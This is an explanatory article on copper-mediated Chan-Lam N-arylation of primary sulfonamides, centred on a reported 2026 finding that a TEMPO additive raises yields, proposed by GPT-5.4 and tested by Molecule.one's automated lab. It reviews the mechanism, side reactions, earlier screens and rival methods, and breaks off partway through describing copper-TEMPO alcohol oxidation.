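# TEMPO as an additive in the Chan-Lam coupling of primary sulfonamides: the June 2026 result from GPT-5.4 and Maria

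## The reaction, the molecules and the result announced in June 2026

Chan-Lam coupling is a copper-mediated reaction that joins a boronic acid to a nitrogen, oxygen or sulfur compound under oxidizing conditions. On 17 June 2026, OpenAI and the chemistry AI company Molecule.one reported that adding TEMPO, a stable radical that acts as a mild oxidant, improves the reaction for primary sulfonamides, which are difficult nitrogen compounds to couple this way. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports, as the main gain, a rise in mean yield (the share of the theoretically possible product that forms) from 16.6% to 25.2%. The share of reactions with a yield above 30% more than doubled. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 proposed the idea, and Molecule.one's Maria system ran 10,080 very small reactions to test it.

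### What the reaction joins

Chemists write this version of the coupling as follows:

R-SO2NH2 + Ar-B(OH)2 → R-SO2NH-Ar

The first compound is the primary sulfonamide. Its sulfur atom is bonded to two oxygens, a nitrogen with two hydrogens, and R, the rest of the molecule. The second compound is the boronic acid, in which a boron group, B(OH)2, is bonded to an aryl group (Ar), a flat aromatic ring such as benzene or pyridine. The reaction, called N-arylation, replaces one hydrogen on the nitrogen with the aryl group to give an N-aryl sulfonamide. A second aryl group can then replace the remaining hydrogen, an unwanted outcome called diarylation or over-arylation.

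Dominic Chan and Patrick Lam at the chemical company DuPont, and David Evans, who was in contact with them, first described the reaction in three back-to-back papers in 1998. They stirred the two partners with copper(II) acetate and a weak base in dichloromethane, at room temperature and open to the air, for one to three days. *The Chan–Lam Reaction* (Halford-McGuff and Watson, 2026) still lists cheap copper, air, ambient temperature and no added ligand (a molecule that binds the metal and adjusts how it reacts) as the typical conditions.

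The Chan-Lam coupling uses simple conditions, but its outcome is hard to predict. West, Fyfe and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Development and Recent Applications of the Chan–Lam Amination*, found no general set of conditions in twenty years of literature, and noted that small changes can decide whether a coupling succeeds. Ordinary amines usually give some product, but primary sulfonamides are harder to couple because their nitrogen is a weak nucleophile, meaning it has little tendency to share its electrons with another atom.

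### Why medicinal chemists want N-aryl sulfonamides

Sulfonamides occur in anticancer drugs, antimicrobials and diuretics. Vemurafenib and dabrafenib, both marketed treatments for melanoma, have an aryl group on the sulfonamide nitrogen, in each case a fluorinated benzene ring.

The usual way to make such a compound is to react a sulfonyl chloride, R-SO2Cl, with an aniline, an aromatic ring with a nitrogen already attached. Chan-Lam coupling starts from the sulfonamide instead. A chemist who has spent many steps building a molecule that ends in SO2NH2 can divide it into portions and attach a different aryl group to each, to learn quickly how the choice of ring affects a drug candidate. West and colleagues describe one such project, in which Manukonda and co-workers looked for inhibitors of PTP1B, an enzyme of the protein tyrosine phosphatase family. They coupled one primary sulfonamide with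 four boronic acids late in the synthesis, using two copper atoms for every molecule of sulfonamide, and obtained yields of 30–38%.

Yields like these can be enough for a first biological test, but they leave little room for a lower one. If the next boronic acid in the series gives almost no product, the chemist has to find another route or drop the compound. In drug discovery, a method that gives acceptable yields with many coupling partners can therefore be more useful than one that gives very good yields with a few.

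### The copper cycle

The accepted mechanism follows a copper atom through three oxidation states. Cu(I), Cu(II) and Cu(III) denote copper that has formally lost one, two or three electrons. Oxidation is the loss of electrons, and an oxidant is a substance that takes them. As West and colleagues set it out, the cycle runs like this:

1. **Binding.** Copper(II) acetate consists of pairs of copper atoms with acetate bridges between them. The nitrogen compound breaks a pair apart and binds to one Cu(II) atom.
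2. **Transmetalation.** The aryl group moves from boron to copper, and the boron leaves as boric acid.
3. **Oxidation to Cu(III).** A second Cu(II) atom takes one electron from the copper that now holds both partners. The first atom becomes Cu(III) and the second becomes Cu(I), an exchange that chemists call disproportionation. The reaction also releases acid at this stage, and the added base neutralizes it.
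4. **Bond formation.** The aryl group and the nitrogen join to each other and leave the Cu(III) atom as the product. This step is reductive elimination, and it leaves the copper as Cu(I).
5. **Reoxidation.** An oxidant, usually oxygen from the air, turns Cu(I) back into Cu(II), and the copper can begin again.

The reaction needs an oxidant because each new carbon-nitrogen bond converts two Cu(II) atoms into two Cu(I) atoms. The best conditions in the June 2026 work used one copper atom for every five sulfonamide molecules. Without reoxidation, that much copper could give a yield of at most 10%. Chemists can add two copper atoms for every sulfonamide molecule, so that the copper itself serves as the oxidant. If they use less, they need another oxidant to take electrons from the Cu(I).

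Much of the evidence for this scheme comes from a simpler reaction that Stahl and co-workers studied in 2009, with methanol in place of the nitrogen compound. They measured how much oxygen the mixture absorbed and how the reaction rate depended on the amount of each ingredient. The reaction consumed two Cu(II) for each boron compound and could proceed without oxygen, which is consistent with a second copper atom acting as the oxidant in step 3. More oxygen did not speed up the reaction, and Stahl's group concluded that reoxidation was fast in their system and that transmetalation limited the rate. A weak nitrogen nucleophile may well behave differently, since the partner bound to copper affects both oxidation steps.

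The cycle is best read as a working model, because chemists are still unsure of the details. In 2017 Vantourout, Miras and colleagues combined spectroscopy, crystallography and computer modelling in *Spectroscopic studies of the Chan-Lam amination*, and presented what they called a complete mechanistic description. Two of these chemists, Vantourout and Watson, later wrote in a review with West and colleagues that a complete description of the reaction "remains elusive". At the time of the review, nobody had isolated the Cu(II) complex that carries the aryl group, and in some systems steps 1 and 2 appeared to occur in the opposite order.

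### How palladium coupling differs

The best-known alternative for bonding aryl groups to nitrogen is the Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, which uses palladium. Its aryl partner is an aryl halide, a ring that carries chlorine, bromine or iodine. Palladium gives up two electrons when it inserts into the carbon-halogen bond, and the halogen leaves as halide. The palladium regains two electrons when the aryl group and the nitrogen join, so the reaction needs no outside oxidant.

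Both partners in a Chan-Lam coupling are nucleophiles. Neither can accept the two surplus electrons, so the chemist has to add an oxidant. But the conditions are gentler than in palladium couplings. Many Chan-Lam reactions run at room temperature with an inexpensive copper salt, while palladium couplings generally need heat and often strong bases and expensive catalysts.

### What else happens to the boronic acid

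The oxidizing conditions that keep copper active also expose the boronic acid to several side reactions:

- **Oxidative deboronation** replaces the boron group with a hydroxyl group, so that Ar-B(OH)2 becomes a phenol, Ar-OH.
- **Homocoupling** joins two aryl groups that both came from the boronic acid. In the oxidative form, a phenol from the first side reaction couples with fresh boronic acid to give a diaryl ether, Ar-O-Ar. In the reductive form, two rings join directly as a biaryl, Ar-Ar.
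- **Protodeboronation** replaces the boron group with hydrogen and leaves the plain arene, Ar-H.

Oxidative deboronation is the side reaction that matters most for the TEMPO result. Lam traced the oxygen in the phenol to water in the mixture, which competes with the intended partner for the boronic acid in a Chan-Lam reaction. Dry solvents and molecular sieves, porous solids that soak up water, therefore reduce the problem. Air may add to it. Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues point out in *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, the preprint presenting the June 2026 result, that when oxygen reoxidizes Cu(I), it can leave behind peroxides and related species that attack the boronic acid. A stronger oxidant could then speed up both the reoxidation of copper and the loss of boronic acid.

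Each phenol molecule has already used up one boronic acid molecule and can consume another by forming a diaryl ether. Chemists commonly compensate by adding 1.5 to 3 times as much boronic acid as the reaction strictly requires, which costs money and makes the product harder to purify.

### Amounts and yields

Chemists state the amount of each reagent relative to the compound that limits how much product can form, here the sulfonamide. One equivalent (1 eq.) means one molecule of reagent for each molecule of sulfonamide. For small quantities they use mol%, with 100 mol% equal to 1 eq. The supporting information for *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings* lists what went into each well under the best screening conditions:

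| Ingredient | Purpose | Amount per well | Relative amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary sulfonamide | nitrogen partner | 0.4 µmol | 1 eq. |
| Boronic acid | source of the aryl group | 0.516 µmol | 1.29 eq. |
| Copper(II) acetate | mediates the coupling | 0.08 µmol | 20 mol% |
| TEMPO | additive under test | 0.8 µmol | 2 eq. |
| Potassium carbonate | base | 0.8 µmol | 2 eq. |

High-throughput experimentation (HTE) means running many reactions side by side, here in plates of 96 wells. Each well held less than 29 microlitres of liquid, roughly half a drop, in a mixture of dimethylacetamide (DMA) and diglyme. The plates stayed at 60 °C for 18 hours. The later reactions run by hand each used 0.225 mmol of sulfonamide, more than 500 times the amount in a well.

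The screening yields are estimates because each well held too little product to isolate and weigh thousands of times over. Even at 100% yield, a well would hold 0.4 µmol, or about a tenth of a milligram of a typical product. An instrument separated the contents of each well by liquid chromatography and recorded how much light the product absorbed. Molecule.one compared that signal with the signal from a known amount of caffeine and corrected it using a computer prediction of how strongly each product absorbs light. The company has kept the details of the prediction and the yield calculation confidential. An error in one product's predicted absorption would change all of that product's yields by the same factor, so comparisons with and without TEMPO are more reliable than the absolute yields.

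### TEMPO

TEMPO is short for 2,2,6,6-tetramethylpiperidinyloxyl. The molecule has a ring of five carbons and one nitrogen. The nitrogen carries an oxygen atom, and each carbon next to the nitrogen carries two methyl groups.

TEMPO is unusual because it has an unpaired electron, shared between its nitrogen and oxygen atoms, which makes it a radical. Most radicals react within a fraction of a second, often with each other, but TEMPO is an orange-red solid that can be stored on a shelf. Its four methyl groups crowd the reactive site, and the sharing of the electron stabilizes it further. TEMPO belongs to a family of stable N-O radicals called aminoxyls, or nitroxyls. A close relative, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO or TEMPOL, has an extra hydroxyl group on the far side of the ring. TEMPOL is cheaper than TEMPO and dissolves better in water, and the plastics industry uses it on a large scale.

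Organic chemists know TEMPO mainly as a reagent for oxidizing alcohols. In the Stahl oxidation, TEMPO and a copper salt together convert alcohols into aldehydes, with air as the ultimate oxidant. TEMPO can take up an electron and a proton to become a hydroxylamine, TEMPO-H, which oxygen can convert back into TEMPO. Chemists also add TEMPO to reactions as a trap to detect short-lived carbon radicals, because it combines readily with them.

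### Who did what

Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes two parts of Maria: Maria AI, a set of chemistry models in an agentic framework (software that can plan and carry out a series of tasks), and Maria Lab, the microlitre-scale laboratory that Maria AI directs.

GPT-5.4 generated and ranked research proposals, settled on primary sulfonamides and suggested mild oxidants such as TEMPO. It later proposed the second round of experiments. Maria turned the chosen plans into laboratory instructions, ran the reactions and analysed the raw data. The human chemists wrote the prompts, guided the model between phases, chose which proposals to test and corrected the experimental plans. They also helped to prepare materials, repeated key reactions by hand and wrote the manuscript.

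This account relies on the two companies' own descriptions, including the one that Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, gave to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. The descriptions differ slightly on how much the model chose. On its website, Molecule.one says that GPT-5.4 and Maria AI picked the research area. Stanisław Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, is more exact in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*. He writes that the team set the goal of improving Chan-Lam coupling for large-scale manufacturing. The model then narrowed that goal to primary sulfonamides.

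According to OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, chemists reviewed the best proposals from the first phase and suggested that the model keep the same starting materials and explore different reaction conditions. That search produced the TEMPO proposal, labelled OAI-M1-03, which was one of four that the chemists selected for the laboratory. Their largest correction to its experimental plan was to rule out the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide, which they feared would react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison. OpenAI calls the process "near-autonomous" because of this human input. The process took three months, from the first prompt on 4 March 2026 to 4 June, when the results went to outside experts.

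## Earlier studies of why primary sulfonamides couple poorly

Sulfonamides were among the first compounds tried in Chan-Lam coupling. According to West and colleagues, one in Chan's 1998 paper gave a 72% yield, compared with 17% for an amide. But success with one sulfonamide has not reliably predicted success with others. Gandhi, Brown and colleagues (2025) searched the literature for *Data Science-Driven Discovery of Optimal Conditions and a Condition-Selection Model* and found only 19 examples of primary sulfonamides in this coupling, in 18 papers and patents. Most were simple molecules. Some of the patents described complex ones, but often with high copper loadings, sometimes one equivalent or more.

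### A weak hold on copper

The sulfonyl group (SO2) pulls electron density away from the neighboring nitrogen, which makes the nitrogen's lone pair of electrons less available to copper.

Vantourout and colleagues measured how a weaker nitrogen partner affects the copper by comparing piperidine with aniline, a weaker donor. Both are amines, so the results apply to sulfonamides only by extension. Copper(II) acetate contains pairs of copper atoms that are inactive in the coupling. To test whether each amine could split these pairs, the chemists used electron paramagnetic resonance, which detects unpaired electrons and gives a characteristic signal for single Cu(II) atoms. Piperidine split the pairs immediately, but aniline did so to a similar extent only at more than ten times the concentration.

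The pairs can also re-form during the reaction, because acetate and acetic acid make single copper atoms pair up again. Added potassium acetate lowered the yield with aniline but not with piperidine, which binds copper strongly enough to compete with the acetate. The chemists also isolated crystals of one inactive form, a copper pair with extra acetate attached. When they used these crystals as the copper source, the yield from piperidine fell from 87% to 50%.

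A weak nitrogen partner also slows the oxidation of Cu(I) back to Cu(II). Vantourout's group tracked this step by colour change. Cu(I) acetate stirred in acetonitrile under air did not oxidize, even with triethylamine, the usual base. It oxidized quickly when acetic acid was added. When an amine was also present, oxidation was faster with piperidine than with aniline, probably because the amine binds to Cu(I) and makes it easier to oxidize.

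The need for acid helps explain why the coupling is so sensitive to the choice of base. Too little base leaves acid that ties up the nitrogen partner and re-forms the inactive pairs, while too much slows the reoxidation of Cu(I).

Results with sulfenamides, closer relatives of the sulfonamides that have a sulfur-nitrogen bond but no oxygen on the sulfur, fit this picture. In *A combined experimental and computational study of ligand-controlled Chan-Lam coupling of sulfenamides*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2024) used 10 mol% copper and obtained 87% of the product under pure oxygen, 37% in air and 8% under argon. Without reoxidation, the copper could account for a yield of only 5%. More oxygen had not increased the rate of Stahl's reaction with methanol, so reoxidation seems to limit the coupling of some nitrogen partners much more than it limited his reaction.

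Low electron density on nitrogen cannot fully explain the poor coupling. Gandhi and colleagues found that sulfonamides with electron-withdrawing groups gave higher yields on average than electron-rich ones, the opposite of what nucleophilicity alone would predict. Acidity is the likely reason. An electron-withdrawing group makes the N-H easier for a base to remove, and the resulting anion binds copper better than the neutral sulfonamide does. How weak a nucleophile a sulfonamide is therefore depends partly on the base used.

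### The second N-H

A primary sulfonamide still has one N-H after the first coupling, so it can be arylated a second time. In the screening reactions that Gandhi and colleagues ran, 10% gave more than 10% of the diarylated compound. Most of the others were selective for the product with one aryl group.

The risk of diarylation varies a great deal with the conditions. Gandhi's group needed pure samples of both products from each sulfonamide to calibrate their instruments. They made most of these samples by adapting a method that Watson's group had designed for arylating secondary sulfonamides, which already carry a substituent on nitrogen. The method gave both products in the same flask when applied to primary sulfonamides. When the chemists replaced air with pure oxygen in Watson's original method, the yield of the wanted product generally rose slightly, but so did the yield of the diarylated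 one. Any additive that makes the mixture more oxidizing could have the same effect, so a higher total conversion is not enough to show that the additive helps.

### Where the boronic acid goes

Even a successful Chan-Lam coupling can waste much of its boronic acid. The standard reaction that Vantourout and colleagues ran with piperidine gave an 87% yield, but side reactions consumed roughly half of the boronic acid. The reaction started with 200 molecules of boronic acid for every 100 of piperidine. Of those 200, 87 became product, 68 lost their boron to protodeboronation, 6 became phenol, and about 32 went into diaryl ether.

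Water made the losses worse. Without molecular sieves, phenol rose from 6 to 45 molecules on the same scale, and the product yield fell to 65%. With aniline, phenol rose from 4 to 51 and the yield fell from 92% to 60%.

Vantourout's group then looked for the stage at which the phenol forms. Their calculations all but ruled out the Cu(III) intermediate forming a carbon-oxygen bond instead of a carbon-nitrogen bond, since the carbon-nitrogen bond was favoured by 36.9 kcal/mol. They next stirred the boronic acid for an hour with one equivalent of copper and no amine. Cu(I) acetate converted 40% of the boronic acid into phenol, while Cu(II) acetate converted 9%. They therefore attributed the phenol to Cu(I) that has released its product but has not yet been reoxidised. The longer reoxidation takes, the more boronic acid this Cu(I) can convert into phenol.

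The same test gave a different result for protodeboronation, which consumed 56% of the boronic acid with Cu(I) and 63% with Cu(II). The amount of piperidine mattered more. With equal amounts of piperidine and boronic acid, 41% of the boronic acid ended as plain arene and the yield was 49%. Doubling the piperidine cut the arene to 14% and raised the yield to 72%. Vantourout's group concluded that protodeboronation happens mainly when the aryl group has no other reaction available. A sulfonamide that binds copper weakly would leave the aryl group without an alternative more often, so the slow coupling and the loss of boronic acid probably worsen each other.

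Peroxides formed from oxygen, which Rzymkowski's group pointed to, are also a plausible cause, since hydrogen peroxide is a standard reagent for turning boronic acids into phenols. But Vantourout's group found evidence for Cu(I) and water as the cause, and did not identify a peroxide by-product. Where peroxide appears in the couplings that West and colleagues review, chemists add it deliberately as an oxidant. One such method uses di-tert-butyl peroxide with alkyl boronic esters. Its developers reported no problem with oxidation of the boron compound, but this peroxide reacts much less readily with boron compounds than hydrogen peroxide does.

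More oxygen should protect the boronic acid if the damage comes from Cu(I) that has not yet been reoxidized, because it would speed reoxidation, but it could increase the damage if peroxides are the cause. Both mechanisms may operate, and an oxidant that reoxidizes copper without forming peroxides would help in either case.

### Groups that tie up copper

Copper can also bind the nitrogen partner too strongly. Schaper's group studied couplings with a copper complex that has a built-in ligand, which made it easier to follow than a simple copper salt. *Chan–Evans–Lam Couplings with Copper Iminoarylsulfonate Complexes* reports kinetic and spectroscopic evidence that copper and the nitrogen partner form complexes that do not lead to the product. Electron-rich anilines, which bind copper more strongly, could inhibit the reaction.

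Drug-like molecules often contain several nitrogen atoms that can bind a metal. West and colleagues describe two medicinal chemistry projects in which nitrogen-rich rings gave yields of 15% and 6.5%. The chemists who obtained the 15% yield suspected that the number of ring nitrogens and crowding around the reaction site had lowered it. In the sulfenamides that Han and colleagues studied, sulfur and nitrogen can bind copper at the same time, which favours attachment of the aryl group to sulfur. A ligand that binds copper at three points prevented this and kept the sulfur product to 5%.

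Copper-binding groups clearly affect the coupling of primary sulfonamides, but it is hard to tell in advance whether they will help or harm a particular one. Gandhi and colleagues found that sulfonamides with basic rings such as pyridine or pyrazole gave higher average yields than those without. Their calculations also showed that some sulfonamides can bind copper at two points. Two of these were among the four whose yields their computer model predicted worst, but a third caused no such problem.

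### The 2025 screen of primary sulfonamides

West and colleagues point out that the nitrogen partner influences every step of the copper cycle. This may be why Cundy, an early investigator, wrote of "the somewhat capricious nature of this reaction". Chemists can often tune the conditions for one valuable compound. For example, after a thorough search for the right solvent and ligand, an industrial team attached a cyclopropyl group to a secondary sulfonamide in 90% yield on a scale of 60–80 kg. A medicinal chemist with dozens of new sulfonamides cannot repeat that search for each one.

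Gandhi and colleagues, in Abigail Doyle's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at Johnson & Johnson, looked for conditions that would work for primary sulfonamides as a class. To avoid a biased choice of test compounds, they first described each primary sulfonamide in the company's Janssen library, and 3,547 commercially available ones, by 1,182 calculated properties, which they reduced to a two-dimensional map. The twelve library sulfonamides that had already appeared in published Chan-Lam couplings were all in one corner of the map. The map is only a rough guide, since its two axes capture about a quarter of the variation.

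The team based the selection on properties from quantum-chemical calculations. An algorithm sorted the library into six clusters, and the chemists picked 22 sulfonamides for the screen, drawing from each cluster roughly in proportion to its size and preferring those they could easily obtain. They reserved another 22, including five from outside the library, to test their predictions.

The complete dataset has 3,904 reactions. Most of these (3,072) came from a first screen that combined two boronic acids with four copper sources, four solvents and six base options (five bases and no base). The team then tested 15 more bases under the best conditions, in another 480 reactions. They collected the data in triplicate and measured yields against pure samples of 64 products, so the yields are more reliable than the estimates from the June 2026 screens.

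About 28% of the reactions gave less than 10% of the desired product, and the rest gave 10% to 100%. Whether the boronic acid was electron-rich or electron-poor had little effect. The best solvent was 1,2-dichloroethane (DCE), which gave high yields from all 22 sulfonamides when the base was potassium carbonate or potassium phosphate. Caesium fluoride and potassium tert-butoxide also did well in the second set. Most published Chan-Lam methods use organic bases such as triethylamine or pyridine, which were the wrong kind of base for these reactions.

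It is uncertain why inorganic bases work well with sulfonamides. Gandhi's group suggested that ions from these bases can change how easily copper gains and loses electrons. The group also found that a sulfonamide's reactivity depended on the match between its acidity and the base.

For 16 of the 22 sulfonamides, some other combination of conditions gave a higher yield than the one that worked best across the class.

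### From wells to flasks

The screening conditions needed more work to be reliable in a flask, partly because the mixtures contain undissolved solids. Gandhi and colleagues replaced air with oxygen and changed the solvent to ethanol. Potassium tert-butoxide and caesium fluoride both gave high yields, but the butoxide gave less diarylation, especially in ethanol. Adding ten equivalents of water improved yield and reproducibility. The general recipe is 20 mol% copper(II) acetate, 2 eq. of potassium tert-butoxide and 10 eq. of water in ethanol, under oxygen at 60 °C.

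This mixture is surprising for a Chan-Lam coupling because ethanol can itself couple with a boronic acid, and water supplies the oxygen in the phenol by-product. Yet the chemists did not see the aryl group attach to ethanol.

Further experiments showed that the base reacts with ethanol to form ethoxide, which then adds to the boronic acid to give a negatively charged boronate. Boronate made beforehand gave the same yield, so Gandhi's group proposed that it is an intermediate and helps transfer the aryl group to copper. West and colleagues had warned that a boronate might hinder this step, because the accepted mechanism requires a neutral boron compound. The experiment shows that forming the boronate does no harm here, but not that the boronate reacts directly, since some of it could revert to the neutral acid first.

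With 4-methoxyphenylboronic acid, the procedure gave good to high isolated yields from nearly all the sulfonamides, usually with at most a trace of diarylation. Crowding next to the sulfonyl group mostly caused no problems, though two very bulky sulfonamides reacted poorly. Esters were a problem because the strong base can hydrolyse them, and some compounds with reactive halogens also gave low yields. One sulfonamide gave only a trace of product, probably because copper broke a nitrogen-oxygen bond elsewhere in the molecule.

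For most of the other difficult cases, the chemists went back to potassium carbonate in DCE, at the same copper loading and temperature. This made the couplings work but gave up to 28% diarylation. Apart from the solvent and the oxidant, these conditions are close to those used in the June 2026 work.

The team also made ODM-203, an antitumour compound, in six steps, the last of which was the coupling. The coupling gave a yield of 58% on a 0.05 mmol scale and 50% on a 1 mmol scale. It used four molecules of sulfonamide for each molecule of boronic ester, which is reasonable for a sulfonamide as small and simple as cyclopropanesulfonamide but would be wasteful for one that had taken many steps to make.

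### Predicting conditions for a new sulfonamide

Because the best conditions differed so often, Gandhi and colleagues trained a neural network to rank conditions for a given sulfonamide. Its inputs included the charge on certain atoms, the sulfonamide's acidity and solubility, and the effect of each base on the boronic acid. Its inputs also included simple labels for the base, solvent, copper source, boronic acid and sulfonamide in each reaction. For comparison, they trained a second network on the labels alone.

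They scored the networks in two ways. Spearman's correlation compares the predicted ranking of reactions with the real one, and a perfect match scores 1. The percentile score is closer to what a chemist needs. For each sulfonamide, the team took every set of conditions whose predicted yield was within 5 percentage points of the best prediction, and checked where their real yields ranked among all the results for that sulfonamide. A score of 90 means the recommended conditions beat about 90% of the alternatives on average.

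| Test | Percentile, full model | Percentile, labels only | Correlation, full model | Correlation, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the reactions held back | 94.8 | 94.2 | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| One sulfonamide held back at a time | 85.1 | 83.4 | 0.735 | 0.717 |
| 22 new sulfonamides | 75.2 | 77.3 | 0.468 | 0.474 |

The last row matters most to a chemist with a new compound, and there the chemical information brought no measurable benefit. The labels-only network has no information about a sulfonamide that was not in its training data, so it can only recommend conditions that tend to work for sulfonamides in general, yet it did slightly better than the full model. Gandhi's group argue that the full model follows the trends within individual sulfonamides better, but the scores are little evidence that it had learned why one sulfonamide needs different conditions from another.

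The recommendations were still useful. Two of the new sulfonamides gave 0% and 18% under the general recipe, but both gave more than 60% under conditions from the full model. A sulfonamide that fails under one good set of conditions may therefore couple well under another.

### Rival methods

Watson's group started from the reaction mechanism. They had already improved the coupling of ordinary amines by adding boric acid, which removes acetate and speeds the reoxidation of Cu(I), but this worked poorly for N-aryl sulfonamides. West and colleagues describe how the group then switched the copper source to Cu(MeCN)4PF6, a salt in which a positively charged Cu(I) atom carries four loosely held acetonitrile molecules. The salt contains no acetate and no copper pairs that a weak nitrogen partner would have to split. The group also chose bases to convert more of the sulfonamide into its anion, which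 they expected to speed up the reoxidation of copper.

With aryl boronic esters, the method gave yields of 35–96% over 25 examples, at room temperature and in air. The chemists also used it to make an intermediate for the antiviral compound GSK8175, in 63% yield on a 15 g scale. Its main drawbacks are that it needs a lot of copper (50–60 mol%) and tends to diarylate primary sulfonamides.

Gandhi and colleagues compared the method from Watson's group directly with their own. Their method gave higher yields for nine of the eleven sulfonamides and similar yields for the other two. The comparison was somewhat uneven because Watson's group had developed their method for adding a second aryl group, for which it remains the better choice.

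| | General recipe (Gandhi and colleagues) | Fallback recipe (Gandhi and colleagues) | Watson's method, as Gandhi and colleagues ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | copper(II) acetate, 20 mol% | copper(II) acetate, 20 mol% | Cu(MeCN)4PF6, 50 mol% |
| Base | potassium tert-butoxide, 2 eq. | potassium carbonate, 2 eq. | potassium phosphate, 8 eq. |
| Solvent | ethanol with 10 eq. of water | DCE | acetonitrile |
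| Temperature | 60 °C | 60 °C | room temperature |
| Main drawback | strong base attacks esters | up to 28% diarylation | high copper loading, diarylation |

Palladium-catalyzed coupling does not require a boronic acid. Shekhar, Dunn and colleagues (2011), in *A General Method for Palladium-Catalyzed Reactions of Primary Sulfonamides with Aryl Nonaflates*, coupled primary sulfonamides with aryl nonaflates, which are reactive compounds made from phenols. The best conditions used palladium, the bulky phosphine ligand t-BuXPhos and potassium phosphate in tert-amyl alcohol.

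The nitrogen's low reactivity is also a problem with palladium catalysts. In *High-Throughput Discovery and Evaluation of a General Catalytic Method for N-Arylation*, Becica, Hruszkewycz and colleagues (2019) searched for a catalyst that could make N,N-diaryl sulfonamides, which have two aryl groups on nitrogen. They chose palladium with another phosphine, AdBippyPhos, which was essential for attaching heteroaromatic rings (those containing atoms such as nitrogen). The better ligands were bulky at a distance from the palladium but left the metal accessible. Like Watson's method, this one was designed for diaryl products, so it does not directly solve the problem of adding just one aryl group to a primary sulfonamide.

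Palladium's reactivity towards carbon-halogen bonds also limits its use on molecules that must keep a bromine or chlorine for a later step. In the copper coupling, Gandhi and colleagues used boronic acids with chlorine and bromine on the ring, and both halogens remained in place.

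## Earlier uses of TEMPO and the reasoning behind the proposal

The methods that Gandhi's and Watson's groups developed for primary sulfonamides rely on air or pure oxygen to reoxidize copper. Chemists had also tried other oxidants in Chan-Lam coupling, including TEMPO, which Patrick Lam's group was using by 2001. GPT-5.4 suggested testing this known but little-used additive on primary sulfonamides, which couple poorly.

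### TEMPO in Lam's early work

*New aryl/heteroaryl C-N bond cross-coupling reactions* (Lam, Clark and colleagues, 1998) reported the coupling of boronic acids with aromatic rings that contain an N-H. *Advances in Carbon–Element Bond Construction under Chan–Lam Cross-Coupling Conditions* (Vijayan, Rao and colleagues, 2020), a review that Lam co-wrote, lists these rings as imidazoles, pyrazoles, triazoles, tetrazoles, benzimidazoles and indazoles. The 1998 reactions ran in air with 1.5 equivalents of copper(II) acetate. Each new bond uses two Cu(II) atoms, so this much copper could give a 75% yield without reoxidation, which limited how much the choice of oxidant could matter.

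The oxidant became more important once chemists tried to use less copper. *Copper-catalyzed general C-N and C-O bond cross-coupling with arylboronic acid* (Lam, 2001) reported two catalytic systems that formed both carbon-nitrogen and carbon-oxygen bonds: copper(II) acetate with TEMPO in air, and copper(II) acetate with oxygen.

Neither paper is a clear precedent for sulfonamides. The 1998 work was on ring nitrogens, and the abstract of the 2001 paper describes the coupling as general without listing the nucleophiles, which may have included a sulfonamide. Chan, Monaco and colleagues (1998) coupled sulfonamides using copper(II) acetate and a tertiary amine, but without TEMPO. Rzymkowski and colleagues describe their study as the first report that TEMPO improves the coupling of primary sulfonamides compared with air alone. That could be true even if Lam's group had tried a sulfonamide and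 seen no benefit.

According to Rzymkowski's group, TEMPO only occasionally did better than oxygen in Lam's comparison, and Lam's group tried few examples of any one class of nucleophile. The TEMPO reactions were run in air, so the comparison was between oxygen and a combination of TEMPO and air.

Vijayan and colleagues describe several other catalytic methods from those years that worked without TEMPO. In 2001, Collman's group coupled imidazoles using 10 mol% of a copper complex in oxygen or air, and Buchwald's group coupled amines in air with 5–20 mol% copper(II) acetate and a fatty acid. In 2003, Batey and Quach used 10 mol% copper(II) acetate under oxygen. Chemists working with such nucleophiles had little reason to add another reagent. West and colleagues write that TEMPO and pyridine N-oxide, another solid oxidant, can help in certain cases but add cost and complexity.

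A small set of examples could also have missed a benefit limited to some substrates. Vijayan and colleagues note that boronic acids with electron-withdrawing groups couple poorly, because such an aryl group makes the copper bound to it harder to oxidize. An additive that helped mainly with these boronic acids would show little benefit in a test on ones that couple more easily.

### Other oxidants and mediators

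Rzymkowski's group found only two later studies that deliberately used TEMPO or a close relative to develop a Chan-Lam method. In 2016, Bao and Tranmer used TEMPO in a continuous-flow process that passes the reaction mixture over solid copper. Copper metal has to lose electrons before it can enter the catalytic cycle, so an oxidant in such a reactor probably also helps oxidize the metal.

In 2025, Li, Han and Zhang used 4-hydroxy-TEMPO to couple 2-aminopyridines with boronic acids. Their reaction joins the partners at two points to form a new ring, which requires removing four electrons instead of the usual two. It therefore depends more on the oxidant than a simple N-arylation does.

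Most work on added oxidants has used di-tert-butyl peroxide or similar bulky peroxides. Kim and Lee applied this approach to sulfonamides in 2021, but they attached alkyl groups and made tertiary sulfonamides, which have no N-H left. Roy and colleagues (2025) used di-tert-butyl peroxide with copper(II) fluoride to arylate amides and other nitrogen compounds. Amides, like sulfonamides, are weak nucleophiles. The reasoning record that OpenAI published for the TEMPO proposal describes Roy's work as the strongest recent precedent for the proposal's screen of oxidants. But Roy's group used boronic esters, so it was uncertain whether the method would work with boronic acids.

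A 2021 method by Walker, Manabe, Brusoe and Sevov uses electricity instead of oxygen to reoxidize the copper. A dissolved compound called a redox mediator carries electrons from the copper to an electrode. Each mediator molecule can do this repeatedly, so a small amount is enough. The mediator reoxidized copper quickly, and amines coupled faster than in air. This is good evidence that air can reoxidize copper too slowly, but it comes from amines rather than sulfonamides, and GPT-5.4 did not assume that the mediator was equivalent to TEMPO.

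### Copper and TEMPO in alcohol oxidation

In 2013, Hoover, Ryland and Stahl published a detailed study of how copper and TEMPO work together in the Stahl oxidation of alcohols to aldehydes. In outline, the cycle has four steps:

1. Two Cu(I) atoms react with oxygen from the air. They become Cu(II), with a peroxide group between them.
2. TEMPO-H, the hydroxylamine left over from an earlier cycle, gives hydrogen to this copper-oxygen species. TEMPO forms again, and the copper ends up as Cu(II) hydroxide.
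3. The alcohol replaces the hydroxide on copper and loses the proton from its O-H group.
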